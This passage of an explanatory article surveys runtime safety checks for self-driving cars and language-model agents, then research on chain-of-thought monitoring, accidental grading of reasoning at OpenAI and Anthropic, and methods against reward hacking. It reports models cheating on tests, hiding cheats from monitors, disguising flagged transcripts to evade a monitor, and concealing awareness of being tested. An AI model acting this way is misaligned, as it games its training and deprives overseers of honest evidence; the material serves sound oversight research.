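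Other recalls in 2026 also involved cars that detected a hazard and gave it too little weight. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes a car that detected possible flood water on a 40 mph road in April and slowed down, but still drove in. In May, seven cars drove between cones into freeway lanes under construction. Waymo attributed this to the system wrongly prioritising other freeway hazards, failing to recognise the construction zone, or both, in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026).

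Waymo's August post gave a police officer's hand signals as an example of what its vision-language model helps the driver interpret. Three months later, the company recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles, partly because they had failed to stay stopped for such signals (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*).

### The argument with end-to-end companies

An end-to-end driving system is a single network that turns sensor data directly into driving commands. Waymo argues that it is hard to tell how such a network reaches a decision, and calls its validation layer "non-negotiable". Srikanth Thirumalai, who runs Waymo's onboard software, told Axios that even the best AI models still hallucinate and that a car can't reload and try again. He said Waymo had found that pure end-to-end systems didn't meet its safety bar, but the company has not published that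 comparison. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* points out that the standards Waymo recommends favour a company with its long head start.

Wayve, a London company that builds end-to-end systems, had answered the general argument a month earlier. In Claims Journal's *Wayve Courts Automakers With AI Driving System That Learns Like Humans* (2026), Wayve's vice president of AI, Vijay Badrinarayanan, said that pre-programmed safety logic "becomes brittle" in situations its programmers did not foresee, whereas human drivers stay safe by adapting cautiously. The article adds that Wayve's own network produces a safety map of surrounding traffic and identifies safe paths. Wayve's chief executive, Alex Kendall, accepts that more data alone won't remove hallucinations. In Sequoia Capital's *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0*, he says the architecture must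 be both end-to-end and functionally safe.

The two companies' approaches are more similar than their slogans suggest. Waymo also trains its foundation model end to end, and Wayve also wants safety built into the design. They disagree about whether a separate component with fixed limits should have final control over what the car does. The school-bus failure gives some support to each position. A firm rule about stop arms would have kept the cars stopped. But the failure arose when a feature that had worked for some time interacted with a new prediction method, which is close to what Wayve means by brittle. A firm rule would also leave a car stranded behind a bus with a broken stop arm unless someone had written an exception.

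No public test settles which approach is safer. Siddartha Khastgir, a professor of safe autonomy at the University of Warwick, told Reuters he "wouldn't say that one technology is safer than the other". Nissan, which plans to use Wayve's system, considers it the most advanced but finds it hard to see how the system makes decisions.

### What Waymo has not published

Neither of Waymo's accounts gives the number of times the onboard layer intervenes, per mile or in total. They also leave out what the car does after a refusal, and whether Waymo tests new drivers in simulation with the layer switched off, as Hamilton and colleagues did with their docking controllers. The recall report omits the number of school bus encounters, so readers can't calculate a failure rate from the 12 citations. NHTSA had asked for that number a week before the report, in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025),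 along with an explanation of the decisions behind each violation.

Waymo also doesn't say whether it uses the layer's interventions in training. If it doesn't, and the Critic evaluates only how the car actually moved, the layer could hide the driver's worst proposals from the Critic. Waymo could avoid this by recording every refusal for the Critic to review, and may already do so.

If the layer's refusals are used in training, a drop in refusals could mean that the driver has learned to drive more safely, or that it has learned which unsafe paths the layer accepts. The cars in the school-bus incidents would have looked perfect by this measure if the layer never rejected their paths. To tell whether driving had become safer, Waymo would need evidence that doesn't come from the layer, such as police citations, footage from cameras on the buses, or simulated runs without the layer.

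## Written rules that stop or redirect a language-model agent

Researchers working on language-model agents have published the details that Waymo leaves out, including the rules themselves and what happens after a refusal. In *AgentSpec*, Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025) introduced a small programming language in which users write safety rules for these agents. They tested it on agents that run code, operate household robots and drive cars.

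A language-model agent works in a loop. The model reads the user's request and the results so far, proposes an action, and receives the outcome as more text. AgentSpec can check its rules before an action runs, after a result arrives, and when the agent finishes.

### The form of a rule

Each rule has a trigger, a condition and a response. Here is one for an agent that is about to delete files, put together from components in the paper:

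```
rule @inspect_deletion
trigger PythonREPL
check is_destructive_cmd
enforce user_inspection
end
```

The trigger, `PythonREPL`, fires when the agent is about to run Python code. The condition is a short function that returns true if the code contains a destructive command such as `rm`, which deletes files. The response is to pause the agent and ask the user. A rule with several conditions applies only when all of them are true.

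Unlike a shield computed from temporal logic, a written rule comes with no model of the environment and no proof that a safe action will remain available later. According to the survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), runtime rules provide guarantees only for one step or a short horizon.

### Four possible responses

Suppose a user asks the agent to free up disk space, and the agent proposes to delete a folder of old logs that also contains a report. With the response `stop`, the task ends, so the report survives but the disk stays full. With `user_inspection`, the deletion goes ahead if the user approves, and otherwise the task ends. With `invoke_action`, the software runs an action the rule's author chose in advance, such as moving the folder to a recycle bin.

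That substitution is an override, like a backup controller's. Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LEANGUARD*, tried a more flexible version that resembles a projection filter. Their program searches for a small edit that makes a refused call provably comply with the rules. It found one for 88 of 252 refusals caused by a wrong value in the call, typically in 2 milliseconds. The researchers ran the search on recorded refusals, so the agents never received the edits.

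The fourth response, `llm_self_examine`, returns the violation to the model. Write Δ for the model, u for the user's request and s for the situation as the model currently sees it. The next action a then comes from one of these:

```
ordinary step:      a = Δ(u, s)
override:           a = the action written in the rule
self-examination:   a = Δ(u, s′)   where s′ reflects the notice of the violation
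```

Δ is the same in the first and last lines because only the model's input changes, not its weights. After reading that the folder contains a report, the model might delete just the logs, compress them or ask the user. The model can fit its new action to the request, which a substitute chosen in advance may not do, but nobody knows beforehand what it will propose. The effect lasts only while the notice stays in the model's input, so the agent could propose the same deletion in a new session.

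The new proposal therefore needs its own check. In *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (2026), the message to the agent lets it refuse the request or revise the action, and states that the guardrail will check any new action. *GuardianAgentBench* keeps a call blocked once the retries run out, but not every design does. In *Think Before You Act*, an agent gets two chances to revise a call that changes data, and its next proposal then goes ahead unchecked. This prevents endless loops, but the check can't guarantee compliance.

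### Whether the reason helps

Wang and colleagues give no separate results for self-examination. Sankar and colleagues tested directly whether giving an agent a reason helps, using customer-service tasks and five models with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters. They told some agents only that a call had not run. They told others this and also which rule they had broken, and gave them a hint, such as to ask the customer for confirmation.

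| Measure | No checks | Refusal only | Refusal with reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 72.7% | 68.9% | 70.9% |
| Blocked calls | – | 983 | 719 |
| Refused actions later completed within the rules | – | 34 | 48 |

Giving a reason for a refusal mainly reduced the number of blocked calls, many of which were repeats. The two-point difference in completed tasks between the refusal arms could be due to chance. Even with a reason, agents later completed only 9.1% of refused actions, although some of those actions should never have gone ahead.

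A second chance can help even when the message contains no useful information. *Think Before You Act* tested this by flagging every data-changing call once, whether or not it was wrong. Without checks, GPT-4.1 solved 26% of airline tasks in all three attempts. It solved 28% with the blanket flags and 40% with the real checks. For gpt-oss-120b, the blanket flags raised the figure from 32% to 42%, as much as the real checks did.

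### Tests on code, household robots and driving

Wang and colleagues report that hand-written rules stopped more than 90% of unsafe code. They gave an agent 750 risky instructions, 30 in each of 25 categories, and it planned to run code for 422 of them. The rules flagged 333 of those programs, or 79%. In two categories, the agent's code did not contain the flaw it had been asked for. Without those categories, the rules flagged 333 of 364 programs, or 91%, which is probably the source of the reported figure. The researchers then inspected the flagged programs and approved 58 as harmless, so 275 were stopped. The test doesn't show whether the rules would stop file deletion, because the agent refused all 30 instructions to delete sensitive files.

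The household-robot agent completed up to 79% of hazardous tasks without rules, depending on the type of hazard, and none when the rules were in place. The share of safe tasks it completed also fell with the rules, from 58.6% to 54.3%. In one example, the agent plans to fill a mug with water, find a laptop and pour the water on it. A rule stops the last step because a laptop isn't on the list of things that may get wet. That rule covers 96 hazardous cases.

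The driving test used Apollo, driving software, in eight scenarios where it had broken traffic laws or got stuck. With rules, it complied in every run. When a vehicle is less than 10 m ahead, for example, one rule changes the distances Apollo keeps when following, yielding and overtaking. The rules and scenarios came from an earlier project, so the test shows that AgentSpec can apply such rules but doesn't show that they would work in new situations.

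Checking the conditions took an average of 2.8 milliseconds for code, where whole runs took 25.4 seconds, and 1.1 milliseconds for robots, where whole runs took 9.8 seconds. These checking times exclude the response itself, and waiting for a user or for another answer from the model takes much longer.

### Rules written by a language model

Wang and colleagues also had OpenAI's o1 model write the rules. For code and robots, they gave it a tenth of the risky cases as examples and tested its rules on the rest.

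The rules o1 wrote caught 87% of risky code, but some covered only the files named in the examples it was given and missed similar ones. For robots, 96% of the flags were correct, but the rules missed 29% of hazardous cases. The paper also describes the 96% as the share of risky cases stopped, which contradicts the 29% miss rate. One rule banned pouring, even for watering a houseplant. For driving, o1 received no examples, and its rules prevented violations in five of the eight scenarios. A speed limit meant for fog and rain applied only in the fast lane.

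Newer models still write faulty rules. In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) used a 26-billion-parameter model to turn written company policies into rules. The model turned an instruction to authenticate users before any action into a rule that blocked every tool until the user had logged in, including the two tools needed to log in. Automatic checks repaired or rejected 37% of the proposed rules for an airline and 13% of those for a shop. A leading commercial model made some of the same mistakes.

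Yu and colleagues also tested their rules on recorded runs of an agent without checks. In one domain, they found a rule that would have refused 95.9% of the calls to one tool in successful runs. With the corrected rules in force, the share of data-changing calls that broke the encoded policy fell from 66.3% to 2.6% for the airline and from 30.8% to 6.9% for the shop.

### Cases the rules do not cover

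Written rules depend on what their writers foresaw. *Representation Transitions Reveal Emerging Safety Risks in Multi-Turn LLM Agents* (2026) reports that AgentSpec rules written for one set of tools caught almost no violations with a different set.

Some violations also depend on earlier steps. In the comparison in *VIGIL* (2026), AgentSpec missed about half of all violations, which the researchers attribute to checking actions one at a time. But AgentSpec's definition allows a condition to read the whole run so far, so the result may partly reflect how the researchers wrote the rules.

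Checks on single actions can't make an agent take a required action later. *Soteria* (2026) gives the example of an agent that must read a file back after writing it. Such a check can block a bad write, but it can't make the agent read the file afterward. Soteria instead checks the agent's whole plan before the agent starts.

An action can also follow every rule and still be wrong. If a customer asks to cancel Tuesday's flight and the agent cancels Wednesday's, it may not have broken any company policy. In *Think Before You Act*, 42 of 101 incorrect calls violated none of the written checks, because the checks covered the policy and not the user's request.

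### The cost of blocking

Overly strict rules can prevent an agent from doing much of its legitimate work. In one of Sankar and colleagues' tests, agents could read records but not change them. The success rate of direct attacks fell from 57.9% to 5.9%, but the completion rate for legitimate tasks also fell, from 53.1% to 12.5%. In telecom, where tasks rarely required changes, the completion rate stayed at about 75%.

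In *The Verifier Tax*, Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) measured how two small open models fared after an action was blocked. The better model completed 21% of the simpler tasks in which at least one action had been blocked, and in complex retail tasks the rate was close to zero. Tasks that trigger blocks may be harder, so the blocks may not explain all of these failures. The checking systems also processed 2.0 to 2.8 times as much text.

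Blocking some actions can also help an agent complete its task. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) studies actions that silently corrupt a database and make the task impossible to finish. Yu and colleagues report that the paper's four hand-written checks raised one model's success rate from 29.6% to 42.0%.

### Claude Code's auto mode

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a 2026 system for checking the actions of Claude Code, the company's programming agent. A second language model checks the agent's riskier actions, such as shell commands, against the user's instructions and more than twenty written block rules. The system returns a reason with each refusal. The second model doesn't receive the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use them to get an action approved.

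After a refusal, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to look for a safer route. Three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, stop the agent and bring in a person. Anthropic published these error rates:

| Stage | Harmless actions blocked | Real unauthorised actions missed | Synthetic data leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast check alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Fast check, then reasoning about flagged actions | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

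The 17% miss rate comes from only 52 actions, or about nine misses, so the true rate is uncertain. If errors are independent, a 0.4% rate of wrong blocks gives a session with 200 checked actions a 55% chance of at least one. Anthropic says a wrong block usually leads to a single retry, because the agent finds another way.

Asking the user instead works only if the user pays attention. In a test reported in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 1,053 paid testers each saw one planted dangerous command among their approval requests. They rejected it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers weren't working on their own projects, which may have made them less careful. Still, ordinary users are unlikely to inspect flagged code as closely as Wang and colleagues did.

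These figures come from the company itself, which still recommends human review for high-stakes changes. BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review*, a second-hand account of a stress test, reports that auto mode did much worse there, missing 81% of actions that exceeded the agent's authority and blocking 20% of acceptable ones. The test varied how clearly users worded their requests, so its error rates may not apply to everyday work.

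### Corrected runs that look competent

In *Think Before You Act*, the software discards each flagged draft and removes the feedback after one use, so the saved history looks the same whether the agent was right the first time or needed correcting. The researchers therefore count the flags separately. On airline tasks, the checks sent back about 0.4 drafts per task for GPT-4.1 and 0.08 for Claude Opus 4.6.

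Masking can hide an agent's attempts to break a rule. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (Yu, Carroll and Bentley, 2026) describes a simulated bank that blocked every transfer above $1,000. Llama 3.1, an older model, still attempted one in 82% of the cases that required arithmetic first, but the bank's balances would have shown no violations.

A useful log records the rejected proposal, the rule, the message and the agent's next action. *GuardianAgentBench* sends a person the full history and all the feedback only after the retries have failed, so successful corrections need to be logged separately. Engineers could also train a model on these records, though that carries its own risks. Without training, the agent's weights stay fixed, so a fall in refusals means something else has changed, such as the tasks, the instructions or the rules.

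## When reasoning text was graded by accident

An agent's intent isn't always clear from a log of its actions. If a programming agent edits a test file, it may be correcting a faulty test or making a broken program pass. Its chain of thought can show which, for example if the agent wrote that the real fix was too hard and that it would change the test instead.

Developers therefore use a second language model to read the reasoning and flag text like this. *CoT Monitoring* (CoT is short for chain of thought) describes how OpenAI used GPT-4o to monitor the company's most advanced model at the time. The paper reports that GPT-4o detected reward hacking in programming tasks much better when it could read the reasoning than when it saw only actions and outputs, which suggests that a weaker model can help supervise a stronger one.

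In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and other organisations recommended investing more in this kind of monitoring. They also warned that monitorability, or how well a monitor can detect misbehaviour from a model's reasoning, may be fragile, and asked developers to consider how their decisions affect it.

### The case against grading reasoning

Penalising an agent for planning to cheat can teach it to stop mentioning the plan. Suppose an agent earns 1 point when its program passes the tests. Honest attempts at a hard task pass 30% of the time, and cheating always passes. A grader reads the reasoning and deducts 1 point if the agent says it will cheat.

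| What the agent does | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Tries honestly | 0.3 |
| Cheats and says so in its reasoning | 0 |
| Cheats without mentioning it | 1 |

Training favours silent cheating. Now suppose the grader sees only the finished program, catches half of the cheats and deducts 1 point for each one it catches. Cheating then earns 0.5 points on average, whether or not the agent admits it. The agent still learns to cheat, but it gains nothing by hiding the plan, so developers can find the problem and fix the tests.

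OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) reports experiments showing that penalising bad reasoning can remove the visible signs of misbehaviour while most of the misbehaviour remains. *Predicting when RL training breaks chain of thought* notes, however, that in some earlier experiments the reasoning stayed readable under similar pressure. A developer who discovers that a grader has seen a model's reasoning therefore still has to find out whether the exposure did any harm.

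### What OpenAI disclosed

OpenAI faced this question in May 2026, when it published *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* (RL is reinforcement learning). Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation that had commented on a draft, summarises and assesses the findings in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*.

In some of its training, OpenAI uses language models as graders that read a transcript of what the model did and give it a score, which feeds into the reward. For some recent models, the transcripts mistakenly included the chain of thought. A grader could then lower a score because of something in the reasoning, even if nobody had asked it to judge the reasoning. OpenAI found the error after it built a system that automatically detects when graders can see the chain of thought and ran it on past training.

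The affected models included GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.4 Instant. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of trajectories (complete attempts at a training task).

In one of three checks for damage, OpenAI compared the scores of graders that could see the reasoning with those of graders that couldn't. The two groups agreed about as often as graders that couldn't see it agreed with each other when given slightly different instructions.

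OpenAI also tracked a monitorability score through the affected stages of training, and the score stayed fairly constant. *Monitoring Monitorability* introduced the tests behind this score, which measure how much a monitor can learn from a model's reasoning. OpenAI repeated the training for GPT-5.4 Instant, again with no effect on the score, but did not repeat it for GPT-5.4 Thinking.

Finally, OpenAI ran experiments in which graders put pressure on the reasoning, and found that this didn't change the properties it measured, such as the confidence the reasoning expressed. All but one of the experiments applied this pressure to more samples than the training of any released model had. OpenAI concluded that the accidental grading was unlikely to have had substantial effects.

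### Redwood's 80%

Redwood Research mostly agreed. It judged that the evidence removed 80% of the concern that news of the error alone would have caused. For example, if the news had raised someone's estimate of a risk from 2% to 7%, the evidence would bring it back to 3%. The 80% figure does not mean that Redwood was 80% confident that the models are fine.

The tests make a large effect unlikely, and the reviewers had no major objection to the monitorability score. They were still concerned about a small effect repeated over a huge amount of training. Graders with slightly different instructions might disagree 3% of the time, in which case OpenAI's comparison couldn't rule out that seeing the reasoning changed 1% of scores. If the whole training run used ten trillion tokens (pieces of text), 1% of the affected 1.5% would be 1.5 billion tokens. That could be more training than almost any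 published study has used to measure how quickly grading damages reasoning. OpenAI didn't publish the true amount, which is commercially sensitive.

Redwood Research gives an example of damage the tests could miss. Suppose a model mentions a goal of gaining power in 0.1% of the affected trajectories, and the grader lowers the score only in those cases. These cases would be about 1.5 in 100,000 of all trajectories. (The review's figure is ten times larger, apparently because of an arithmetic slip.) The model could learn to leave out these remarks while the rest of its reasoning, and so its monitorability score, stayed the same.

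The reviewers estimated a roughly 3% chance that the error had suppressed this kind of remark. OpenAI staff told them that the example was unlikely but couldn't share the reasons. Even if the error had suppressed such remarks, a monitor would probably still detect the model planning a harmful action. Developers would mainly lose evidence about the model's goals, and later models trained on its outputs might also leave out such remarks.

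OpenAI's experiments on the amount of grading don't fully answer this concern, because a model may stop making rare admissions of bad intentions sooner than it loses a general habit such as sounding confident. Redwood Research wanted similar experiments on such admissions. It also asked for the average difference between scores given with and without the reasoning, relative to the normal spread of rewards, which would directly measure the pressure on the reasoning.

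The verdict also depends on trusting OpenAI. The company answered the reviewers' most important questions by adding information to its post, but several of its reassurances still rest on unpublished evidence. The reviewers call the post "absolutely not convincing" for a reader who suspects OpenAI of selecting favourable results.

### Anthropic's incidents

Anthropic had disclosed a similar error a month earlier, in its risk report on Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic says the code that calculates rewards could access the chain of thought in about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes. These episodes involved operating a computer's graphical interface, office tasks, and a small set of science and engineering tasks. In some cases the code included preference models, which are trained to judge how good a response is. The same error affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

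Anthropic had previously given a different impression. In December 2025, the company wrote in a note added to the documentation for Claude Opus 4.5 that it had continued its practice of not training on the chain of thought (Anthropic, 2025). In its February 2026 risk report on Opus 4.6, it wrote that it did not train models in ways that would directly encourage their reasoning to "appear in any particular way". The Mythos report repeats this sentence with "generally" added, and then describes the error.

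Redwood Research lists two more cases in *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*. A separate error in Opus 4.6 exposed the reasoning to graders in less than 0.01% of samples, mostly near the end of training. Claude Opus 4's reasoning was also visible to graders, apparently because Anthropic hadn't clearly decided whether to avoid this.

Redwood Research argues that the smaller Opus 4.6 error should have led Anthropic to prevent the larger one. It estimates that checking 100 random inputs to the reward code would probably have revealed the larger error. The arithmetic supports this, since if 8% of inputs are affected, a random sample of 100 has a 99.98% chance of including at least one of them. For the smaller error, the chance is at most 1%. A better check for rare errors is to change only the reasoning in many transcripts and see whether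 the reward changes. Redwood guesses that a reliable process would have taken a couple of person-weeks to set up.

The critique also credits Anthropic for reporting the errors and notes that Anthropic's safety case didn't rely much on readable reasoning. Anthropic itself says that reading a model's reasoning isn't generally a reliable way to detect attempts at harm. The critique praised OpenAI for apparently keeping its models' reasoning out of training, shortly before OpenAI disclosed its own error.

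### Whether the exposure changed Claude's reasoning

In the comments on *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT*, readers disagreed about whether it mattered that graders had seen the reasoning. One argued that a grader checking whether an office task was finished has no reason to reward or penalise the reasoning. Another replied that graders often have broader instructions and would naturally penalise a stated intention to cheat. Anthropic's mention of preference models supports the second reader for at least some tasks, because those models judge more than whether a task is finished.

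Anthropic doesn't know whether the error significantly affected Mythos Preview's reasoning, but thinks it plausibly had some effect on the model's ability to keep secrets. In one test, a model must complete a hidden side task without a monitor noticing. When the models wrote long chains of thought, Mythos Preview succeeded 3.8% of the time, compared with about 0% for earlier models. But Mythos Preview was worse than Opus 4.6 at keeping a password secret in long conversations. It also solved mathematics problems just as well when researchers paraphrased its reasoning, so it wasn't relying on a code hidden in the wording.

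Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports another gap between the model's reasoning text and its internal activity. Tools that examine this activity indicated that, in about 29% of transcripts from behavioural testing, Mythos Preview suspected it was being tested but didn't write this down. Nobody has linked this to the grading error. A more capable model might leave more out of its reasoning text anyway, so the best way to isolate the error's effect would be to repeat the training without it.

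Factors other than the errors may also have had an influence. Anthropic starts training with transcripts from earlier Claude models, some of which had incentives to keep harmful content out of their reasoning. Mythos Preview also sometimes writes text resembling its reasoning in its replies to users. Graders can legitimately judge those replies, and what the model learns from their scores may carry over to its private reasoning. One of the critics suspects this carry-over has affected Claude's openness more than the accidents have. For similar reasons, Redwood Research warns against focusing too much on accidental grading. According to *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026), badly specified rewards can also reduce monitorability.

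### Why a clean result is hard to interpret

Grading may distort reasoning text, which is a main source of evidence about the model. Suppose one model in ten has a hidden goal, and such a model would reveal it in its reasoning during testing 90% of the time. A model whose reasoning looks clean then has about a 1% chance of having a hidden goal. If grading has cut the rate of revealing it to 10%, that chance is about 9%. The developer sees the same clean reasoning in both cases and doesn't know which figure applies.

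Researchers can avoid part of this problem by testing models on tasks where they know from other evidence what the model did. If they know that a program cheats, they can measure how often a monitor detects the cheating from the reasoning. This would show whether models had become less open about cheating on similar tasks, but not whether they had stopped mentioning a goal that no test covers.

To test how repeated feedback helps a model evade a monitor, Anthropic took transcripts of reward hacking that its training monitor reliably flagged and asked Mythos Preview to disguise them. After one rewrite, the monitor still rated every case as severe. When the model had up to 50 attempts and could read the monitor's reasoning between them, it got about 40% of the cases rated below severe. Training against a monitor could involve far more than 50 attempts, although the model wouldn't normally see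 the monitor's reasoning.

Anthropic says it doesn't train against this monitor. When monitoring reveals a serious problem, the company builds a separate test for it and corrects it using data separate from both the monitoring and the test. This keeps the monitor useful for checking whether the correction worked. Fixing a grader that was accidentally shown reasoning text stops further training pressure on the reasoning, but removing what the model has already learned requires another method.

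### Rewarding informative reasoning

Keeping graders away from the reasoning may not be enough to keep it useful for monitoring. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra could evade reasoning monitors when instructed to. OpenAI staff quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor* attribute the model's lower monitorability to greater intelligence rather than to direct pressure on its reasoning.

*Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) proposes training models to write reasoning that is informative about what they do next. Earlier researchers rewarded models when a monitor judged them correctly, but the gains were limited and inconsistent. The new method doesn't use a monitor, so the model has no particular monitor to learn to evade.

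For each prompt x, the model writes several chains of thought z, each followed by an output o. The reward for the i-th pair is:

```
(1 / length of oᵢ) · [ log p(oᵢ | x, zᵢ) − log( average over k of p(oᵢ | x, zₖ) ) ]
```

Here p is the probability the model assigns to the output after a particular chain of thought. Suppose a model writes four pairs of reasoning and program, and the first program simply contains the expected answers. If the model stated this plan in its reasoning, the program might have a probability of 0.8 after its own reasoning and 0.1, 0.1 and 0.2 after the other three chains of thought. The average is 0.3, so the value in square brackets is log(0.8/0.3), or about 0.98. If the reasoning was so vague that the program was equally likely after all four, the value is zero.

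The method caps rewards at the 75th percentile of each group to focus on the least informative reasoning. It also penalises the model for changing which outputs follow a given chain of thought. Without this penalty, the model could earn the reward by inventing a private code in which, for example, "consider the edge cases" means "cheat".

### Three deliberately degraded models

Anwar and colleagues first trained GPT-OSS-120B to shorten its reasoning, which lowered the model's monitorability on a set of science questions from 3.79 to 3.48 out of 4. Their method recovered 56% of the loss and kept 80% of the reduction in length. On two other sets of questions it recovered 42% and 24%, well short of the "most or all" in the paper's summary. Simply rewarding longer reasoning was also competitive with their method here.

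The second model, based on Qwen2.5-7B, had learned to pass visible programming tests by cheating and to hide the cheating from a monitor. The third was a customer-support model that denied product defects. It had learned, from documents describing a monitor and a threat of shutdown, to hide its strategy, though its reasoning was never directly graded.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Programming: attempts that cheated | 86.3% | 26.6% |
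| Programming: cheats the monitor caught | 1.4% | 37.4% |
| Programming: other attempts wrongly flagged | 2.9% | 3.9% |
| Customer support: defects denied | 55.6% | 24.5% |
| Customer support: denials the monitor caught | 39.5% | 93.1% |

Undetected cheating fell from about 85% to 17% of programming attempts, mostly because the model cheated less. The monitor still missed more than half of the remaining cheats. Longer reasoning doesn't explain the improvement, since a model rewarded only for length wrote about as much, but the monitor caught 3.9% of its cheats.

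Without the penalty against private codes, the monitor wrongly flagged 20.1% of the programming model's other attempts, and fewer programs worked properly. But the customer-support model completely stopped denying defects.

The method also worked on models that nobody had deliberately degraded. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, a monitor's balanced accuracy in predicting whether the model would respond safely rose from 63.8% to 74.6%, even though the reasoning became shorter.

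Anwar and colleagues haven't established whether these gains survive further training or determined attempts at evasion. The reward also doesn't guarantee that people can understand the reasoning, and it might not bring back the rare admissions that Redwood Research worries about losing. A hidden goal that doesn't affect the current answer provides no information about that answer, so the model gets no extra reward for mentioning it.

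## Confining what is learned from flagged behaviour

Keeping a monitor out of training, as Anthropic does, preserves it as a check, but cheats that it flags may keep earning reward until someone fixes the task. Penalising those cheats instead gives an advantage to the ones the monitor misses.

### One hundred cheating attempts

In an invented example, a model makes 100 cheating attempts in one round of training, and the monitor flags 80. It misses the other 20 because they use a method it doesn't recognise. Training penalises the flagged attempts, while the unflagged ones keep their full reward. Suppose the flagged method becomes half as common each round, while the unflagged one becomes 50% more common.

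| Round | Flagged | Unflagged | Total | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 20 | 100 | 80% |
| 2 | 40 | 30 | 70 | 57% |
| 3 | 20 | 45 | 65 | 31% |
| 4 | 10 | 68 | 78 | 13% |
| 5 | 5 | 101 | 106 | 5% |

Total cheating has risen slightly, but a developer who counts only flags would think it had fallen by 94%. Discarding the flagged attempts has a similar effect, because the 20 unflagged ones still earn their reward. Grading reasoning text can also favour cheating that the text doesn't mention, and penalising a rover when its monitor intervenes can favour clipping obstacles outside the monitor's beam.

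The result would be different if the monitor missed cheats at random. Suppose an unflagged cheat earns 1 point, a flagged one earns nothing, and honest attempts earn 0.3 on average. If every cheat has the same 80% chance of being flagged, cheating earns only 0.2 on average, and no method of cheating earns more than another.

Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) tested this difference in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, on programming problems where it could cheat by overwriting the tests. They simulated some of their monitors by flipping correct labels at random. Simulated monitors that were right 70% or 90% of the time suppressed cheating at least as well as real monitors that had scored as high or higher before training.

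The real monitors were language-model judges and probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal activity. Most runs with either kind still ended in cheating. When the monitor was a judge, the share of cheats with an explanation after the code rose from 5% to 29%, and these explanations made the judge slightly less accurate. In three of these runs, the judge's accuracy fell by 43%, and the accuracy of three other judges not used in training fell by 30% to 34%. When one penalty was given double weight, 40% of runs degenerated until the model gave only wrong answers.

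Penalties can work with a better monitor, though. In a task where the model wrote biographies and earned extra reward for invented facts, penalties based on a basic judge didn't reduce invention. A more capable judge with a lower threshold for flagging, combined with easier tasks, cut the rate of invention by 86 percentage points. Wong and colleagues still conclude that no method fully prevented reward hacking without some loss of performance.

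*Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI* (2026) is more favourable to penalties. With each of two monitors of the model's internal activity, deducting reward based on the monitor's output kept cheating low in all three training runs. Afterwards, both monitors still flagged nearly all of a fixed set of cheating responses. This shows that the monitors could still read the model's internal activity, but a fixed set can't reveal new ways of cheating. When the researchers instead built the monitor's output directly into the training objective, the monitors no longer flagged any of the responses.

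### Gradient routing

GRAFT, short for Gradient Routing Adapter Fine-Tuning, uses the monitor's flags without changing the reward. It builds on gradient routing, which Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) introduced as a way to control which parts of a network learn from which data. Ordinarily, every training example can adjust every weight. Gradient routing multiplies each adjustment by a mask, m, that depends on the example:

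```
new weight = old weight − η · m · g
```

Here g is the gradient and η sets the size of the step. A weight with m = 0 doesn't change. If one kind of example can change only a designated part of the network, developers can later delete that part, ideally removing whatever the network learned from those examples. Anthropic has tried a related method, GRAM, which puts hazardous knowledge into removable modules, but has not applied it to its production models.

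### GRAFT step by step

Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, adapt the idea to reward hacking:

1. Engineers freeze the original model and add two adapters, which are small sets of new parameters, to every layer. They will keep one adapter and remove the other.
2. The model attempts tasks with both adapters on. The reward formula scores each attempt, and the monitor flags suspected cheats without changing their scores.
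3. An unflagged attempt updates both adapters. A flagged attempt updates only the removable one, with a gradient twice the usual size.
4. A small share of the training uses only the adapter that will be kept, ideally on tasks where cheating is impossible. These "anchor" updates help the model work without the other adapter.
5. After training, the engineers delete the removable adapter.

The doubling in the third step compensates for the half of the update that the mask blocks. Without the doubling, the model would learn flagged cheats more slowly than unflagged ones, and the flags would again act as a mild penalty.

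GRAFT also corrects the reward calculation. In reinforcement learning, it uses the same group-relative scoring as Dagda and colleagues' driving model. Suppose two flagged cheats earn 1 point each, one honest attempt earns 1 and another earns 0. The group average is 0.75, so the honest attempts would score +0.25 and −0.75, and the adapter that will be kept would learn mostly from negative scores. GRAFT averages only the unflagged attempts, so the honest attempts score +0.5 and −0.5.

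### How removal could take unflagged cheating with it

In the invented example, the 80 flagged cheats update only the removable adapter. The other 20 update both adapters, so some of what is learned from them could remain after the removable one is deleted. Ward and colleagues suggest three reasons why little of it might remain.

The model may never adopt the unflagged method. The flagged method keeps its full reward under GRAFT, so a model that already uses that method gains little by switching.

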